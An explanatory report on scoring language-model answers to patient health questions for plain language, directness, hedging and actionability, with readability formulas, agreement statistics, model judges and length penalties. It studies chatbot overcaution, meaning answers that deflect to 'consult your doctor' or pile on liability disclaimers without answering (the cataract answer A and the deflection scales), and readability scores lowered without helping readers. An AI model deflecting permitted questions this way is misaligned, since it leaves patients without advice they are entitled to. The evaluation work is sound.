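# Evaluating whether language-model answers to patient questions are clear, direct and actionable

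## What is being judged, and the terms needed

Patients put health questions to language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text and write replies. A reply can be medically correct and still not help the patient. It may use words the patient does not know, not answer the question directly, bury the advice under warnings, or stop before telling the patient what to do. Evaluators looking for these failures score answers on plain language, directness, hedging and actionability. These four terms need fixed meanings because studies use many overlapping names. Pal, Wangmo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI/LLMs for Plain Language Medical Information*, reviewed 44 studies of language models as a source of medical information for the public. The studies aimed to measure readability, appropriateness, comprehensiveness, reliability, accessibility and actionability, among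 other qualities. Whatever the quality was called, most of the ratings depended on a clinician's own judgment.

### Two settings

In the first setting, a patient types a question into a chatbot such as ChatGPT and reads the answer. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults from June 2026, in which 34% said they use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A KFF poll, *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), found that 32% had done so in the previous year. In the Pew survey, a quarter of adults used chatbots to work out what was causing a symptom, and 15% used them to help decide whether to see a doctor. The chatbot's answer may be the only advice this last group gets before deciding, and nobody with medical training reads it first.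 About 95% of people who use chatbots for health call the information at least somewhat helpful, but this is weak evidence of quality because a patient who got a vague answer usually has no better one to compare it with.

In the second setting, a patient writes to a clinic through a patient portal, the secure website or app linked to a health system's records, and a language model drafts a reply. A clinician reads the draft and can edit, send or discard it. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool built into the software of Epic Systems, a vendor of electronic health records. It combines the patient's message with selected details from the record and a prompt prepared by Epic, then offers the draft in the clinician's inbox. The clinician remains responsible for whatever is sent. *A scoping review of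 studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found 35 US studies of such drafts. In the live pilots, clinicians seldom used the drafts, and nearly every draft needed edits.

The setting changes what counts as a good answer. A draft reply is written for the clinic to send, often using part of the patient's record, so "ask your doctor" is a poor ending because the patient has just done that. A chatbot usually has no access to the date of the operation or what the surgeon told the patient, so some referral back to the clinic may be the honest answer. Drafting also produces two texts to score, the draft and the message the clinician finally sends. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) describes two problems that can arise when a draft departs from what a clinician would have written. Either the clinician has to rewrite it, which adds to the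 work the tool was meant to reduce, or the clinician doesn't, and poor text reaches the patient.

### A running example

For example, after a surgeon replaces the clouded lens of an eye, people often ask, "Can I swim after cataract surgery?" Answer A is cautious and general.

> Cataract surgery is a common and generally safe procedure, and most people recover well. After any eye operation, it is important to protect the eye while it heals. Water from pools, lakes and hot tubs may contain bacteria that could increase the risk of infection in some cases. Recovery times can vary depending on the individual, the type of surgery and other health conditions. I am an AI and cannot give medical advice. Before returning to swimming or other activities, please consult your doctor.

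Answer B has two sentences.

> No, not for the first month. Call your eye clinic the same day if you have pain, more redness or worse sight.

Both answers are invented examples, written to differ sharply in manner. Neither came from a chatbot or a clinic. Surgeons differ on how long a patient should stay out of the water, so the month in answer B stands for whatever interval the patient's own surgeon sets.

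### The four qualities

Plain language is wording and structure that the intended reader understands on first reading. For example, "contraindicated" is plain to a nurse but not to many patients.

Directness is how fully and how early an answer responds to the patient's question. Answer B responds with its first word. Answer A never responds, and closes with a deflection, which sends the patient elsewhere or changes the subject instead of answering. An answer can be early but incomplete, for example if it opens with "No" and never gives an interval. It can also be complete but late, for example if it doesn't give the interval until its sixth sentence.

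Hedging means using words that weaken or qualify a statement. Answer A has "generally", "may", "could", "in some cases" and "can vary" in four sentences. Its line about being an AI is a disclaimer, a statement about the speaker's limits that adds nothing about the patient's eye. Hedging is hard to score because neither more nor less of it is always better. "Some surgeons allow it sooner" is a true and useful hedge, but "in some cases" doesn't specify which cases, so the patient cannot tell whether it applies. An evaluator has to compare the hedge with the actual uncertainty, which counting the word "may" does not do.

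Actionability is how well an answer tells the patient what to do, when to do it, and what would change the advice. Answer B gives an instruction with a time limit, then a contingency plan, which is advice on what to do if things get worse. The only action answer A recommends is consulting a doctor, and it doesn't specify how soon or about what.

The four qualities are distinct, although they mostly rise and fall together in answers A and B. Four more constructed replies to the swimming question show the differences between them.

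| Reply | Plain? | Direct? | Hedged? | Actionable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Your eye needs time to heal. Ask your doctor." | Yes | No | No | Barely |
| "No." | Yes | Early, but not full | No | No |
| "Avoid aquatic immersion for four weeks postoperatively. Report ocular pain or diminished acuity the same day." | No | Yes | No | Yes, for a reader who can decode it |
| "Probably not for about a month, though some surgeons allow it sooner. Go by the date on your discharge sheet, and call the same day if the eye hurts." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

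The first reply would pass any test based on word and sentence length, but it evades the question. The third contains all the information the patient needs, but in words the patient does not know. It shows that the separation has limits in practice, because advice a reader cannot understand is of little use as guidance, even if it looks complete to the clinician scoring it.

An answer can have all four qualities and still be wrong. For a patient whose surgeon wants six weeks out of the water, answer B is plain, direct and actionable but wrong, and answer A does less harm. A subtler problem is underinformative simplification, where an answer reads easily because it has dropped medical content the patient needs. Answer B arguably does this, because it omits the reason for the rule, which is the risk of infection from the water. A patient who knew that could work out that a hot tub is off limits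 too. Pal and colleagues found oversimplification among the risks that studies of these models reported most often.

### Where the standards come from

In the United States, the Plain Writing Act of 2010 defines plain language as writing that is "clear, concise, well-organized" and suited to its subject and audience, and requires federal agencies to use it in documents for the public. *An introduction to plain language*, the federal government's guide for people who run its websites, gives a more usable test, which is whether readers understand a text the first time they read it. The Act covers matters such as benefits and tax filing, and nobody can enforce it in court. It doesn't apply to private hospitals or chatbot companies, but its definition is reasonable to borrow.

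The health guidance starts from health literacy, a person's ability to find, understand and use health information. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US government body, publishes the *Health Literacy Universal Precautions Toolkit* for clinics. According to the toolkit, the average US adult reads at an eighth- or ninth-grade level, about that of a 14-year-old. Almost a quarter of adults have low literacy, and a third have trouble with numbers. Text written at the average reading level is therefore too hard for about half of adults.

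This is why writers are commonly advised to aim for about a sixth-grade level, two or three grades below the average. *Health Literacy*, a 2005 article in the journal *American Family Physician*, recommends sixth grade or lower for patient education material, preferably with pictures. LER Magazine's *Health literacy*, a trade-press article, attributes the sixth-grade target to the American Medical Association and the National Institutes of Health. AHRQ refers to a recommended level of fourth or sixth grade and warns that some adults will not be able to read even that. It also cautions that a low score on a readability formula does not prove a text is easy to understand.

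These recommendations were developed for leaflets and forms, where one text has to serve everybody. An evaluator who knows nothing about the reader of a chatbot answer or portal message should probably still use sixth grade as the default. The case for a looser target is that each answer or message goes to one person, and the people who use these channels have more schooling than average. In the Pew survey, 44% of college graduates used chatbots for health, against 23% of adults with a high school education or less, and Guo and colleagues found less use of portal messaging among patients with low health literacy. This case seems weak because easy text is little trouble for a skilled reader (the *American Family Physician* article reports that all patients prefer clear and concise medical information), whereas a less skilled reader may not understand hard text at all.

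For actionability, AHRQ points to its Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT), a checklist that gives a text separate scores for how easy it is to understand and to act on. Directness and hedging have no comparable official measure. Neither the Act nor AHRQ's chapter on written materials sets a target for how soon an answer should come or how many qualifications it may carry, so evaluators have to write their own criteria.

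### Rubrics, judges and agreement

Those criteria go into a rubric, a written list with scores attached. One line of a rubric might give 0 points if a reply never answers the question, 1 if it answers in part and 2 if it answers in full. The rubric can be applied by a person or by a model judge, which is a language model told to score answers against it. A model judge can score 10,000 answers where a clinician has time for 100. Its scores are useful only if they resemble those of competent people, and there are several ways to measure how close they are.

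Suppose a clinician and a model judge score the same 100 answers with that 0-to-2 line. The table counts how often each pair of scores occurred.

| | Judge gives 0 | Judge gives 1 | Judge gives 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinician gives 0 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Clinician gives 1 | 5 | 35 | 10 |
| Clinician gives 2 | 0 | 10 | 15 |

Exact agreement is the share of answers on which the two scores match, here 20 + 35 + 15 out of 100, or 70%. Some of those matches would happen by luck. Both raters give a 0 to 25 answers, a 1 to 50 and a 2 to 25, and two raters who handed out scores at random in those proportions would still match 37.5% of the time. Kappa corrects for this by asking how much of the possible improvement over chance the raters achieved:

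kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

When observed agreement is 0.70 and agreement expected by chance is 0.375, kappa is (0.70 − 0.375) / (1 − 0.375), or 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Plain kappa treats a disagreement between 1 and 2 the same as one between 0 and 2. Weighted kappa gives near misses partial credit. If a one-point miss gets half credit, observed agreement rises to 0.85, chance agreement rises to 0.625, and weighted kappa is 0.60. Quadratic weighting, another common scheme, gives a one-point miss on this scale three-quarters credit, so weighted kappa for the same 100 pairs of scores is 0.70. Weighted kappas from two studies are comparable only if the studies used the same weights, and preferably the same scale.

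Agreement between clinicians rating replies to patient messages can be low. Cao and colleagues had six radiation oncology clinicians rate three draft replies to each of 51 patient messages on five-point scales. Averaged over pairs of clinicians, weighted kappa was 0.61 for empathy, 0.58 for completeness, 0.53 for overall quality, 0.36 for clarity and 0.25 for correctness. Clarity is the closest of these to plain language, and the clinicians agreed on it only modestly. A model judge that reached 0.36 with one of these clinicians on clarity would agree with that clinician about as well as the clinicians agreed with each other.

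Kappa can be low even when raters mostly agree. When nearly every answer gets the same mark, chance agreement is high, which leaves little room for agreement beyond chance. Two raters who each pass 90% of answers will match 82% of the time by chance, so 90% exact agreement gives a kappa of just 0.44. Something similar may have happened in the radiation oncology study. Besides kappa, Cao and colleagues calculated the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers. For overall quality, it was 0.48 on Epic's drafts, which averaged 2.95 out of 5, and only 0.22 on the drafts from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which averaged 4.39. The clinicians agreed least about the drafts they rated highest, probably in part because those drafts differed less in quality.

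Correlation, the last of the common measures, runs from −1 to 1 and shows whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, not whether they are the same. If a clinician gives four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a five-point scale and a model judge gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is a perfect 1, exact agreement is zero, and weighted kappa (with credit falling evenly by distance) is 0.33. That judge would be fine for ranking two chatbots but bad for deciding whether a particular reply meets a minimum standard, because it marks every answer one point too high.

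## Scoring plain language

The easiest way to score plain language is with a readability formula, which uses sentence length and word length to estimate a text's reading grade level, the US school grade a person needs to read it. The best-known formula, the Flesch-Kincaid grade, comes from 1975 work on texts for US Navy enlisted personnel. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) surveyed 18 papers on plain-language summaries and found that Flesch-Kincaid was the measure they used most.

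### The Flesch-Kincaid formula

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

One more word in every sentence adds 0.39 of a grade. One more syllable in every ten words adds 1.18, about the same as three more words per sentence. The two answers to the question about swimming after cataract surgery come out like this:

| | Words | Sentences | Syllables | Words per sentence | Syllables per word | Grade |
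| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer A | 84 | 6 | 144 | 14.0 | 1.71 | 10.1 |
| Answer B | 22 | 2 | 24 | 11.0 | 1.09 | 1.6 |

Answer A scores at grade 10.1 (0.39 × 14.0 + 11.8 × 1.714 − 15.59), and answer B at grade 1.6 (4.29 + 12.87 − 15.59). Long words such as "generally", "individual" and "activities" account for about 7.4 of the 8.5 grades between the answers, and sentence length accounts for the rest. Answer A is four grades above the usual sixth-grade target.

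The formula also gives a sensible grade of 12.6 to "Avoid aquatic immersion for four weeks postoperatively. Report ocular pain or diminished acuity the same day". The lowest grade, −0.7, goes to "Your eye needs time to heal. Ask your doctor", which evades the question.

Reading grades for short texts are unstable. Replacing one two-syllable word with a five-syllable word raises the grade of answer A by 0.4 and that of the shorter answer B by 1.6. Many portal messages are closer in length to answer B, so an average grade over many replies is more reliable than the grade of a single reply.

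Bulleted lists can raise the grade if a calculator ignores line breaks. Five bullet points of six words each then count as a single 30-word sentence, which adds 9.4 grades. According to Whittaker and Sun (2025), in *Quality and readability of chatbot responses to patient questions*, calculators' Flesch Reading Ease scores for the same text can differ by as much as 10 points. Flesch Reading Ease uses the same two ratios as the grade formula, with different weights, and runs from 0 (hardest) to 100 (easiest). Ten points is half the width of its college-level band.

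### Lowering the score without helping the reader

A draft reply might use "IOP" (intraocular pressure, the pressure inside the eye). Three invented versions of that reply show what raises the formula's score.

| Version | Grade |
| --- | --- |
| "Do not swim for the first month, and call the clinic the same day if the eye hurts, because pain can mean that your IOP has gone up." | 8.8 |
| "Do not swim for the first month. Call the clinic the same day if the eye hurts. Pain can mean that your IOP has gone up." | 1.0 |
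| "Do not swim for the first month. Call the clinic the same day if the eye hurts. Pain can mean that the pressure inside your eye has gone up." | 1.2 |

Splitting the sentence takes almost eight grades off the score. Shorter sentences may help a little, but a patient who didn't know what IOP was still doesn't, and has lost the word "because", which linked the pain to the phone call. Explaining the term then makes the score slightly worse. (These grades treat IOP as three syllables, the way people say it. Software that treats it as one syllable would favor the unexplained version even more.)

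Developers can do this by accident when they build the formula into a system. *Medical Knowledge Simplification for Patients in the Era of LLMs* (Kafle, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes MediClear, a program that answers questions about diabetes and checks the reading grade of each answer. If the grade is above 6, the program works out whether long sentences or long words raise it more, tells the model to shorten them, and tries again, up to three times. On 30 questions, the average grade fell from 7.1 without simplification to 4.3 with it, and 29 answers met the target. This shows that the model can follow instructions about sentence and word length. Ten people also rated how easy the answers were to understand, but nobody tested whether they had understood them.

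### Do the formulas agree with human readers?

Cachola and colleagues compared eight readability formulas with human ratings from an earlier dataset, in which people rated 60 summaries of 10 scientific papers from 1 to 5 for reading ease. Some summaries were by experts and some by GPT-3, an early language model. They also asked five language models to rate the summaries on the same scale and told them not to use any readability formula. They reversed the sign of most formulas' scores so that a positive correlation always means agreement with the human raters.

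| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
| --- | --- |
| Linsear Write | −0.06 |
| Automated Readability Index | 0.10 |
| Spache | 0.13 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 0.16 |
| Gunning Fog | 0.21 |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 0.29 |
| Coleman-Liau | 0.36 |
| Dale-Chall | 0.37 |
| Five language models | 0.45 to 0.56 |

Six of the eight formulas fall below 0.3. The best, Dale-Chall, combines sentence length with the share of words not on a list of familiar words, so "IOP" would count against a text even though it is short.

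Flesch-Kincaid can misjudge individual texts. The human raters gave 4.05 out of 5 to a summary about a breath test for acute respiratory distress syndrome, which it explains as "a very serious lung disease", but the summary's Flesch-Kincaid grade is 13.9, or college level. A medical abstract full of abbreviations such as GCDC (a bile acid, which the abstract names in full but doesn't explain) gets grade 10, though the best of the five language models rated it 1 out of 5. Among ten collections of scientific summaries, abstracts of computer-science papers ranked second easiest by Flesch-Kincaid and hardest by the same model. Cachola and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using Flesch-Kincaid for plain-language summaries and instead use Dale-Chall, Coleman-Liau and a model judge together.

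The correlation of 0.56 is for Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model. Squaring it gives 0.31, so the model's scores account for about 31% of the variation in the human ratings. Cachola and colleagues also report Kendall's tau, which depends on how often two measures put a pair of texts in the same order. Llama's tau was 0.35, which means that, ignoring ties, it ordered about 68 of every 100 pairs as the human raters did. The Flesch-Kincaid grade had a tau of 0.08, or about 54 pairs in 100, compared with 50 expected by chance.

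An evaluator with several hundred answers from each of two chatbots could reasonably use such a judge to decide which one writes more plainly, because many of the errors on single answers would cancel out. But the judge gets about a third of simple comparisons wrong, so its score isn't a good enough reason to reject a particular draft reply. A score of 4 doesn't show that an answer is plain enough either, because correlation doesn't measure whether a judge is too generous overall.

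The figure of 0.56 also rests on little evidence. With 60 summaries, a rough 95% interval runs from 0.36 to 0.71, and the true uncertainty is probably larger because the summaries cover only 10 papers. The raters scored how easy a text felt but were not tested on whether they understood it, and none of the texts was a reply to a patient. However, the five models are old or small by current standards, so 0.56 is probably not the best that models can do.

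A second, broader comparison, *Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025), tested 15 traditional measures and six model-based ones on five English datasets, using Kendall's tau. Llama 3.3 70B, asked without examples to sort texts into elementary, high school and graduate levels, scored between 0.49 and 0.73, while the Flesch-Kincaid grade scored between 0.15 and 0.58. The best traditional measure was a simple count of difficult words, with an average rank of 8.6 among all the measures.

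The 0.73 is directly comparable with Cachola and colleagues' tau of 0.35 for the same model, but not with their 0.56, which is an ordinary (Pearson) correlation. One likely reason for the gap is that, although both studies used summaries from the same source, Belem and colleagues scored the model against the level an expert writer had aimed for, and got 0.57, whereas Cachola and colleagues used how easy readers found the text. Most of the five datasets also span a wide range by design, for example grade 1 to grade 12. Chatbot answers to patients vary much less (83% of the Flesch-Kincaid grades that Whittaker and Sun collected lie between 10 and 14), so any measure would probably do worse on them.

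Belem and colleagues also examined the reasons raters gave for calling 90 explanations hard or easy. Raters mentioned wording most often, but also whether the topic belonged to a particular stage of schooling and whether the text had examples or analogies. A formula can't count either of the last two. Models don't always do better, though. The worst measure was a small model that other researchers had trained to score readability, possibly because it put nearly every clear and grammatical text in the same class.

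### Jargon and reader models

*REPQA* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds two measures to the Flesch-Kincaid grade. Its test set has 533 common health questions from 27 public sources, each with a reference answer.

The first addition is the share of professional terms, meaning the share of an answer's words that appear on a list of 2,058 medical terms. It catches short technical words that the grade misses. In the split version of the IOP reply, one word in 26 would count, or 3.8%, if the list includes IOP. But if the list also has "cataract", "bacteria" and "infection", answer A scores almost the same, 3.6%, though someone who has just had cataract surgery knows what a cataract is. The measure also counts terms that the answer goes on to explain.

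*From Structured Records to Patient Narratives* (Ayadi, Geissler and Schmidhuber, 2026) uses software that links phrases to a large database of medical concepts and reports the number of concepts per 100 words. This covers far more terms than a fixed list but still can't separate familiar terms from unfamiliar ones.

The second addition is a multiple-choice test taken by a reader model, a language model that stands in for the patient. GPT-4.1 wrote the questions from the reference answers, and a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, tried to choose the right options using the answer under test. If it chose correctly, the answer under test presumably contained the necessary information. In early trials the questions were too easy and the reader model answered from its own knowledge, so GPT-4.1 revised the questions until the right choice depended on the text.

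Even after this repair, a reader model is a weak stand-in for a patient. It can interpret "postoperatively" and "diminished acuity", so it would get full marks on a reply that many patients couldn't follow. It also processes every word, whereas a patient may be tired or frightened and miss some. The test does measure whether the reply contains the information, which makes it a useful check on the formulas. Simplifying a reply by leaving out information can lower its grade level and share of jargon, but the reader model's accuracy can then fall too.

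Qiu and colleagues found that training models with a reward for writing near grade 6 and using little jargon can lower the reader model's accuracy. For Llama 3.1 8B, the training cut the jargon share on questions asking for advice from 2.7% to 1.4%, compared with only asking for plain language, but accuracy fell from 73% to 65%. The loss isn't inevitable, since the same training on Qwen 2.5 7B cut jargon from 2.3% to 0.9% and accuracy rose from 70% to 75%. When Ayadi and colleagues told models to stick closely to a patient's record and keep its uncertainties, the summaries became more faithful but harder to read and more technical.

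### How chatbot answers score

Whittaker and Sun pooled 42 studies, published up to July 2025, with 86 tests of chatbot answers to patient questions. Only 10 tests produced text below college level, and none got down to a sixth-grade level. These results mostly describe older models, since most tests used versions of ChatGPT-3 or ChatGPT-4. Whittaker and Sun rated the certainty of the evidence as very low, partly because few studies reported how they had calculated readability.

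Their own small experiment is more informative. They asked GPT-4o six of the original questions, and the answers averaged 28 on Flesch Reading Ease, which is postgraduate level. Adding one sentence to the prompt, asking for a sixth-grade level, raised the average to 75, about seventh grade, so the hard text was the model's default style.

Answers from newer models also score at high grade levels. Barone, Di Serio and colleagues (2026), in *Can "AI" be a Doctor?*, compared answers from models released in 2025 with text they class as physician-written. On 50 questions from US National Institutes of Health websites, the existing answers averaged grade 11.5, GPT-5 averaged 16.9 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 14.3. On 50 questions that patients had sent to an online consultation service, the doctors averaged 12.5 and GPT-5 averaged 17.6. Prompting again made a large difference. When the prompt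 asked for an empathetic, patient-centered answer, GPT-5 dropped to 10.0 on the first set and 13.1 on the second. All of these averages, including the doctors', are still well above sixth grade.

Clinics write the prompts for their drafting tools or use the vendor's, and they could ask for plain language. A study that reports a chatbot's reading level without giving the prompt is therefore weak evidence of the reading level a clinic would get from the same model.

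The ratings, however, didn't match the formula's ranking. On the first set, patients gave GPT-5's answers an average of 3.2 for comprehensibility and the physician-written text 2.1, though the formula scored GPT-5's text more than five grades harder. Patients may have been responding to better organization or a fuller explanation, which the formula doesn't measure, or to a confident style that made the text feel clear even when they didn't understand it. We can't tell which from the ratings alone.

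### Experiments that tested understanding

*LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment, which Google ran with 4,563 people and 31 short, difficult texts on six subjects, including biomedical research. The researchers randomly assigned people to see the original text, a version simplified by the Gemini model, or both. Half of the groups could look back at the text while answering two five-option multiple-choice questions about it. The researchers excluded people who had studied the subject and people who didn't use English as a primary language.

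People who read the original answered 44.3% of questions correctly, and people who read the simplified version answered 48.2%, a gain of 3.9 points (95% interval 1.6 to 6.3). The gain was largest where the original was hardest, reaching 14.6 points (8.7 to 20.6) on the biomedical texts. The overall gain stayed at about 4 points when people couldn't look back at the text. Gemini's instructions had gone through 824 rounds of automatic revision, with a penalty for losing or distorting information, so a quick request to "make this simpler" might do worse.

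Smaller studies used documents that patients receive. In the randomized trial in *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, people understood an AI-simplified brain scan report better than the radiologist's original, but the trial used only one report. Cheng En Xi (2026), in *Large language models (LLMs) substantially improved patient comprehension of discharge summaries*, describes a study by Kumar and colleagues with a similar result for hospital discharge notes.

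All these comparisons are with text written for professionals, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. Models have done less well against good human plain-language writers. Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, asked crowdworkers to rate summaries by models and by people, and tested their understanding. The ratings were similar, but readers understood the human-written summaries better. This is the strongest reason to distrust ratings of ease, including patients' ratings of GPT-5.

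*ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) got the opposite result with a newer model and a different method. Fifty people without medical training each read three expert-written summaries of medical reviews. For three other reviews, they asked a GPT-5.2 chatbot at least three questions and then read a summary it wrote for them. They scored higher on comprehension questions in the chatbot condition. But everyone read the expert-written summaries first, so practice may have helped, and the chatbot conversation gave people extra time with the material. The 50 were also what remained of 83 people who completed the first stage, and the researchers think they were probably more health-literate than average. The study is decent evidence that asking questions and getting a tailored summary helps comprehension, but weak evidence that the model writes more plainly than an expert.

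None of these experiments tested short replies to a patient's own question, such as answers A and B. *Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication* (Hasani, Richter and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest work under way, two trials in a German neurosurgery department. Patients will get a plain-language version of their medical documents before seeing the doctor.

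### A procedure

It makes sense to score a batch of chatbot answers or draft replies first with the measures that take the least effort, and to add others for more important decisions.

1. Turn bullet points into sentences, use one calculator for every text, and compute the Dale-Chall score. Report the Flesch-Kincaid grade beside it, since published studies and the sixth-grade target use grades. Compare averages over many answers. Both formulas miss whether the text explains its terms, and Flesch-Kincaid also misses short jargon.
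2. Add the share of medical terms. Then have someone without medical training read the flagged words and keep only those that are both unfamiliar and unexplained. This still misses common words used in a technical sense, such as a "negative" test.
3. Add a model judge, with a prompt that asks what background knowledge the text needs and whether it explains its terms. First compare the judge with lay readers' ratings on a sample of the clinic's own messages. A person can also apply the understandability items of PEMAT, which cover organization as well as wording. A judge and a human rater both score how easy a text looks, and readers may understand less than the score suggests.
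4. If a prompt or training has pushed the model toward a reading level, run a reader-model test on the versions before and after. It can show that information has gone missing. It can't show that a patient would understand what is left.
5. Before claiming that patients understand one version better, test people. Assign them at random to a version and ask questions about the content, and include people with low health literacy, whom online panels tend to miss. If each person answers one question, an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 45% to 60% correct takes about 170 readers per version. Detecting the 3.9-point average gain in the Google study would take about 2,600. A comprehension test still misses whether patients go on to follow the advice.

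## Scoring directness, length and hedging

A reply can pass a readability check without answering the question, so directness needs its own check. Raters can judge directness only by comparing the reply with the patient's message.

### Whether the answer comes, and where

Four steps are enough for most messages.

1. Split the message into separate questions. "Can I swim, and do I still need the drops?" contains two, and a reply that deals only with the drops has answered half of it.
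2. Mark each question 2 if the patient could act on the answer without writing again, 1 if the reply answers in part, and 0 if it doesn't answer.
3. Record which sentence the answer starts in and how many words come before it.
4. List anything the patient must not miss, such as a symptom that needs a same-day call, and record where it appears.

The table applies these steps to answers A and B, and to a third reply made from the first five sentences of A followed by all of B.

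| Reply | Mark | Answer starts in | Words before it | Warning about symptoms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer B | 2 | Sentence 1 | 0 | Sentence 2 of 2 |
| Answer A | 0 | Nowhere | – | Missing |
| A's first five sentences, then B | 2 | Sentence 6 | 73 | Sentence 7 of 7 |

The combined reply contains everything in answer B, so a rater who checked only whether it answers the question would score the two the same. But the patient has to read 73 words before reaching that content, and the warning comes where a tired reader is most likely to have stopped. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) had physicians rate chatbot answers, and their definition of poor writing included a very long answer with a critical fact at the very end. Poor writing was the rarest fault the physicians found, but physicians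 paid to read whole answers may be less bothered by a buried warning than patients would be.

The answer shouldn't always come first. If the patient writes "Can I swim yet? My eye has hurt since last night", the reply should start with the pain, and a rater who rewards only an early answer about swimming would reward the wrong reply. Anything urgent on the step 4 list therefore takes priority over the position recorded in step 3.

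Sometimes a good reply depends on a fact the patient hasn't given. All four chatbots in the study by Draelos and colleagues gave a problematic answer to "What should you do when you're pregnant and you bleed?", partly because the right advice depends on how far along the pregnancy is. A good reply gives the advice that holds at any stage and then asks how many weeks pregnant the patient is. It makes sense to give such a reply full marks for directness if the missing fact would change the advice. A reply that only asks questions gets 0, even if the questions are good.

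### Scales for deflection and disclaimers

*MIRA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models give the same medical information however a patient phrases the question. It introduces two five-point scales that show how a reply failed to answer, which marks of 0, 1 and 2 don't. On both scales, 1 is the best score.

| Score | Deflection | Disclaimer density |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | "No deflection": takes up the specific question, and referral to a professional isn't the main response | "No disclaimers": none to speak of, and any caveat is "clinically appropriate rather than liability-motivated" |
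| 2 | "Minimal deflection": a real answer plus "one brief, clearly supplementary deferral" | "Light hedging": one short disclaimer at the end, under about 10% of the response |
| 3 | "Moderate deflection": a partial answer that "sidesteps the most actionable elements", with a prominent referral | "Moderate hedging": two or three disclaimers, or one that is prominent and repetitive, at about 15–25% of the response |
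| 4 | "Strong deflection": mostly redirection, so that "the referral is the functional answer" | "Heavy hedging": disclaimers at the start, middle and end that compete with the information |
| 5 | "Full refusal / total deflection": a refusal, or redirection with "zero relevant medical content" | "Disclaimer-saturated": disclaimers dominate, and the response is built around avoiding liability |

A phrase like "consult your doctor" could count toward either scale, so Xu and colleagues have the rater delete every such phrase and ask whether the rest would still support the patient's judgment. If it would, the phrases count as disclaimers; otherwise, the reply is a deflection. Specific advice about when to seek urgent care counts toward neither scale, because they score it as part of actionability.

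Answer B scores 1 on both scales. It opens with the answer, and "Call your eye clinic the same day if you have pain" is advice about a specific symptom, so it isn't a disclaimer.

Answer A is harder to score. Without its last sentence, it tells the patient that pool water may contain bacteria but not whether or when to swim, so the referral counts as deflection and 4 seems right. The sample answer for a 3, about thyroid lumps, at least mentions what doctors commonly do next. Answer A doesn't, though a lenient rater might still give it a 3 because its sentence about infection is relevant.

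Answer A gets a 2 on disclaimers. The sentence about being an AI is 9 of its 84 words, or 11%, just over the guide figure for a 2. If the rater also counted the referral, the share would be 24% and the score would be 3, but that would penalize the referral on both scales.

The combined reply in the first table would get a 1 for deflection even though its answer comes after 73 words, so a rater still has to record the answer's position. The vaguest phrases in answer A, "in some cases" and "can vary", also barely affect either score, because they are neither referrals nor statements about the speaker. Xu and colleagues use a separate scale for missing content, which covers the information that such phrases replace.

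There is also little evidence on how well a model judge applies these two scales. GPT-5.4-mini, the judge in the study, matched human raters exactly on all 230 answers they checked. But nearly every answer scored 1, and the average for each of the five main models was between 1.000 and 1.002 on both scales. A judge that gave every answer a 1 without reading it would have done about as well, so Xu and colleagues report no kappa for these scales. Before relying on such a judge, an evaluator should add some replies that deserve a 3, 4 or 5 and check whether it scores them correctly. Answer A and the sample answers that come with the scales would be suitable.

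On low-risk questions, five widely used models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, almost never refused or padded their answers with disclaimers. An evaluator scoring recent chatbots on such questions will probably learn more from where the answer appears and how complete it is than from refusals and disclaimers.

### Charging for length

Rubric scores tend to favor long answers. If a rubric has ten points to cover, every extra paragraph is another chance to cover one, and the extra reading usually costs nothing. HealthBench Professional, a test from OpenAI, corrects for this. It has 525 tasks taken from clinicians' conversations with a chatbot, and each task has its own rubric. The score *s* is the number of points earned divided by the number of positive points available. The correction then subtracts an amount that depends on the length of the answer, ℓ, in characters:

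adjusted score = s − c(ℓ − 2000), where c = 2.94 × 10⁻⁵

An answer loses 2.9 points, on a scale of 0 to 100, for every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000 (about 330 words). Shorter answers gain a little.

| Length in characters | Calculation | Effect on a 100-point score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 109 (answer B) | 1,891 × 0.0000294 | +5.6 |
| 502 (answer A) | 1,498 × 0.0000294 | +4.4 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,789 | 789 × 0.0000294 | −2.3 |
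| 4,383 | 2,383 × 0.0000294 | −7.0 |

The last two lengths come from *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026), which describes a system of linked model steps built to answer the HealthBench Professional tasks. Answers from one version averaged 4,383 characters. For the next version, Cruz and Rey-Blanco told the model to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters and to cut filler, preambles and needless headings, but never doses, time limits or warning signs. The average fell to 2,789 characters, and the score from the GPT-5.4 grader rose from 61.7 to 62.7.

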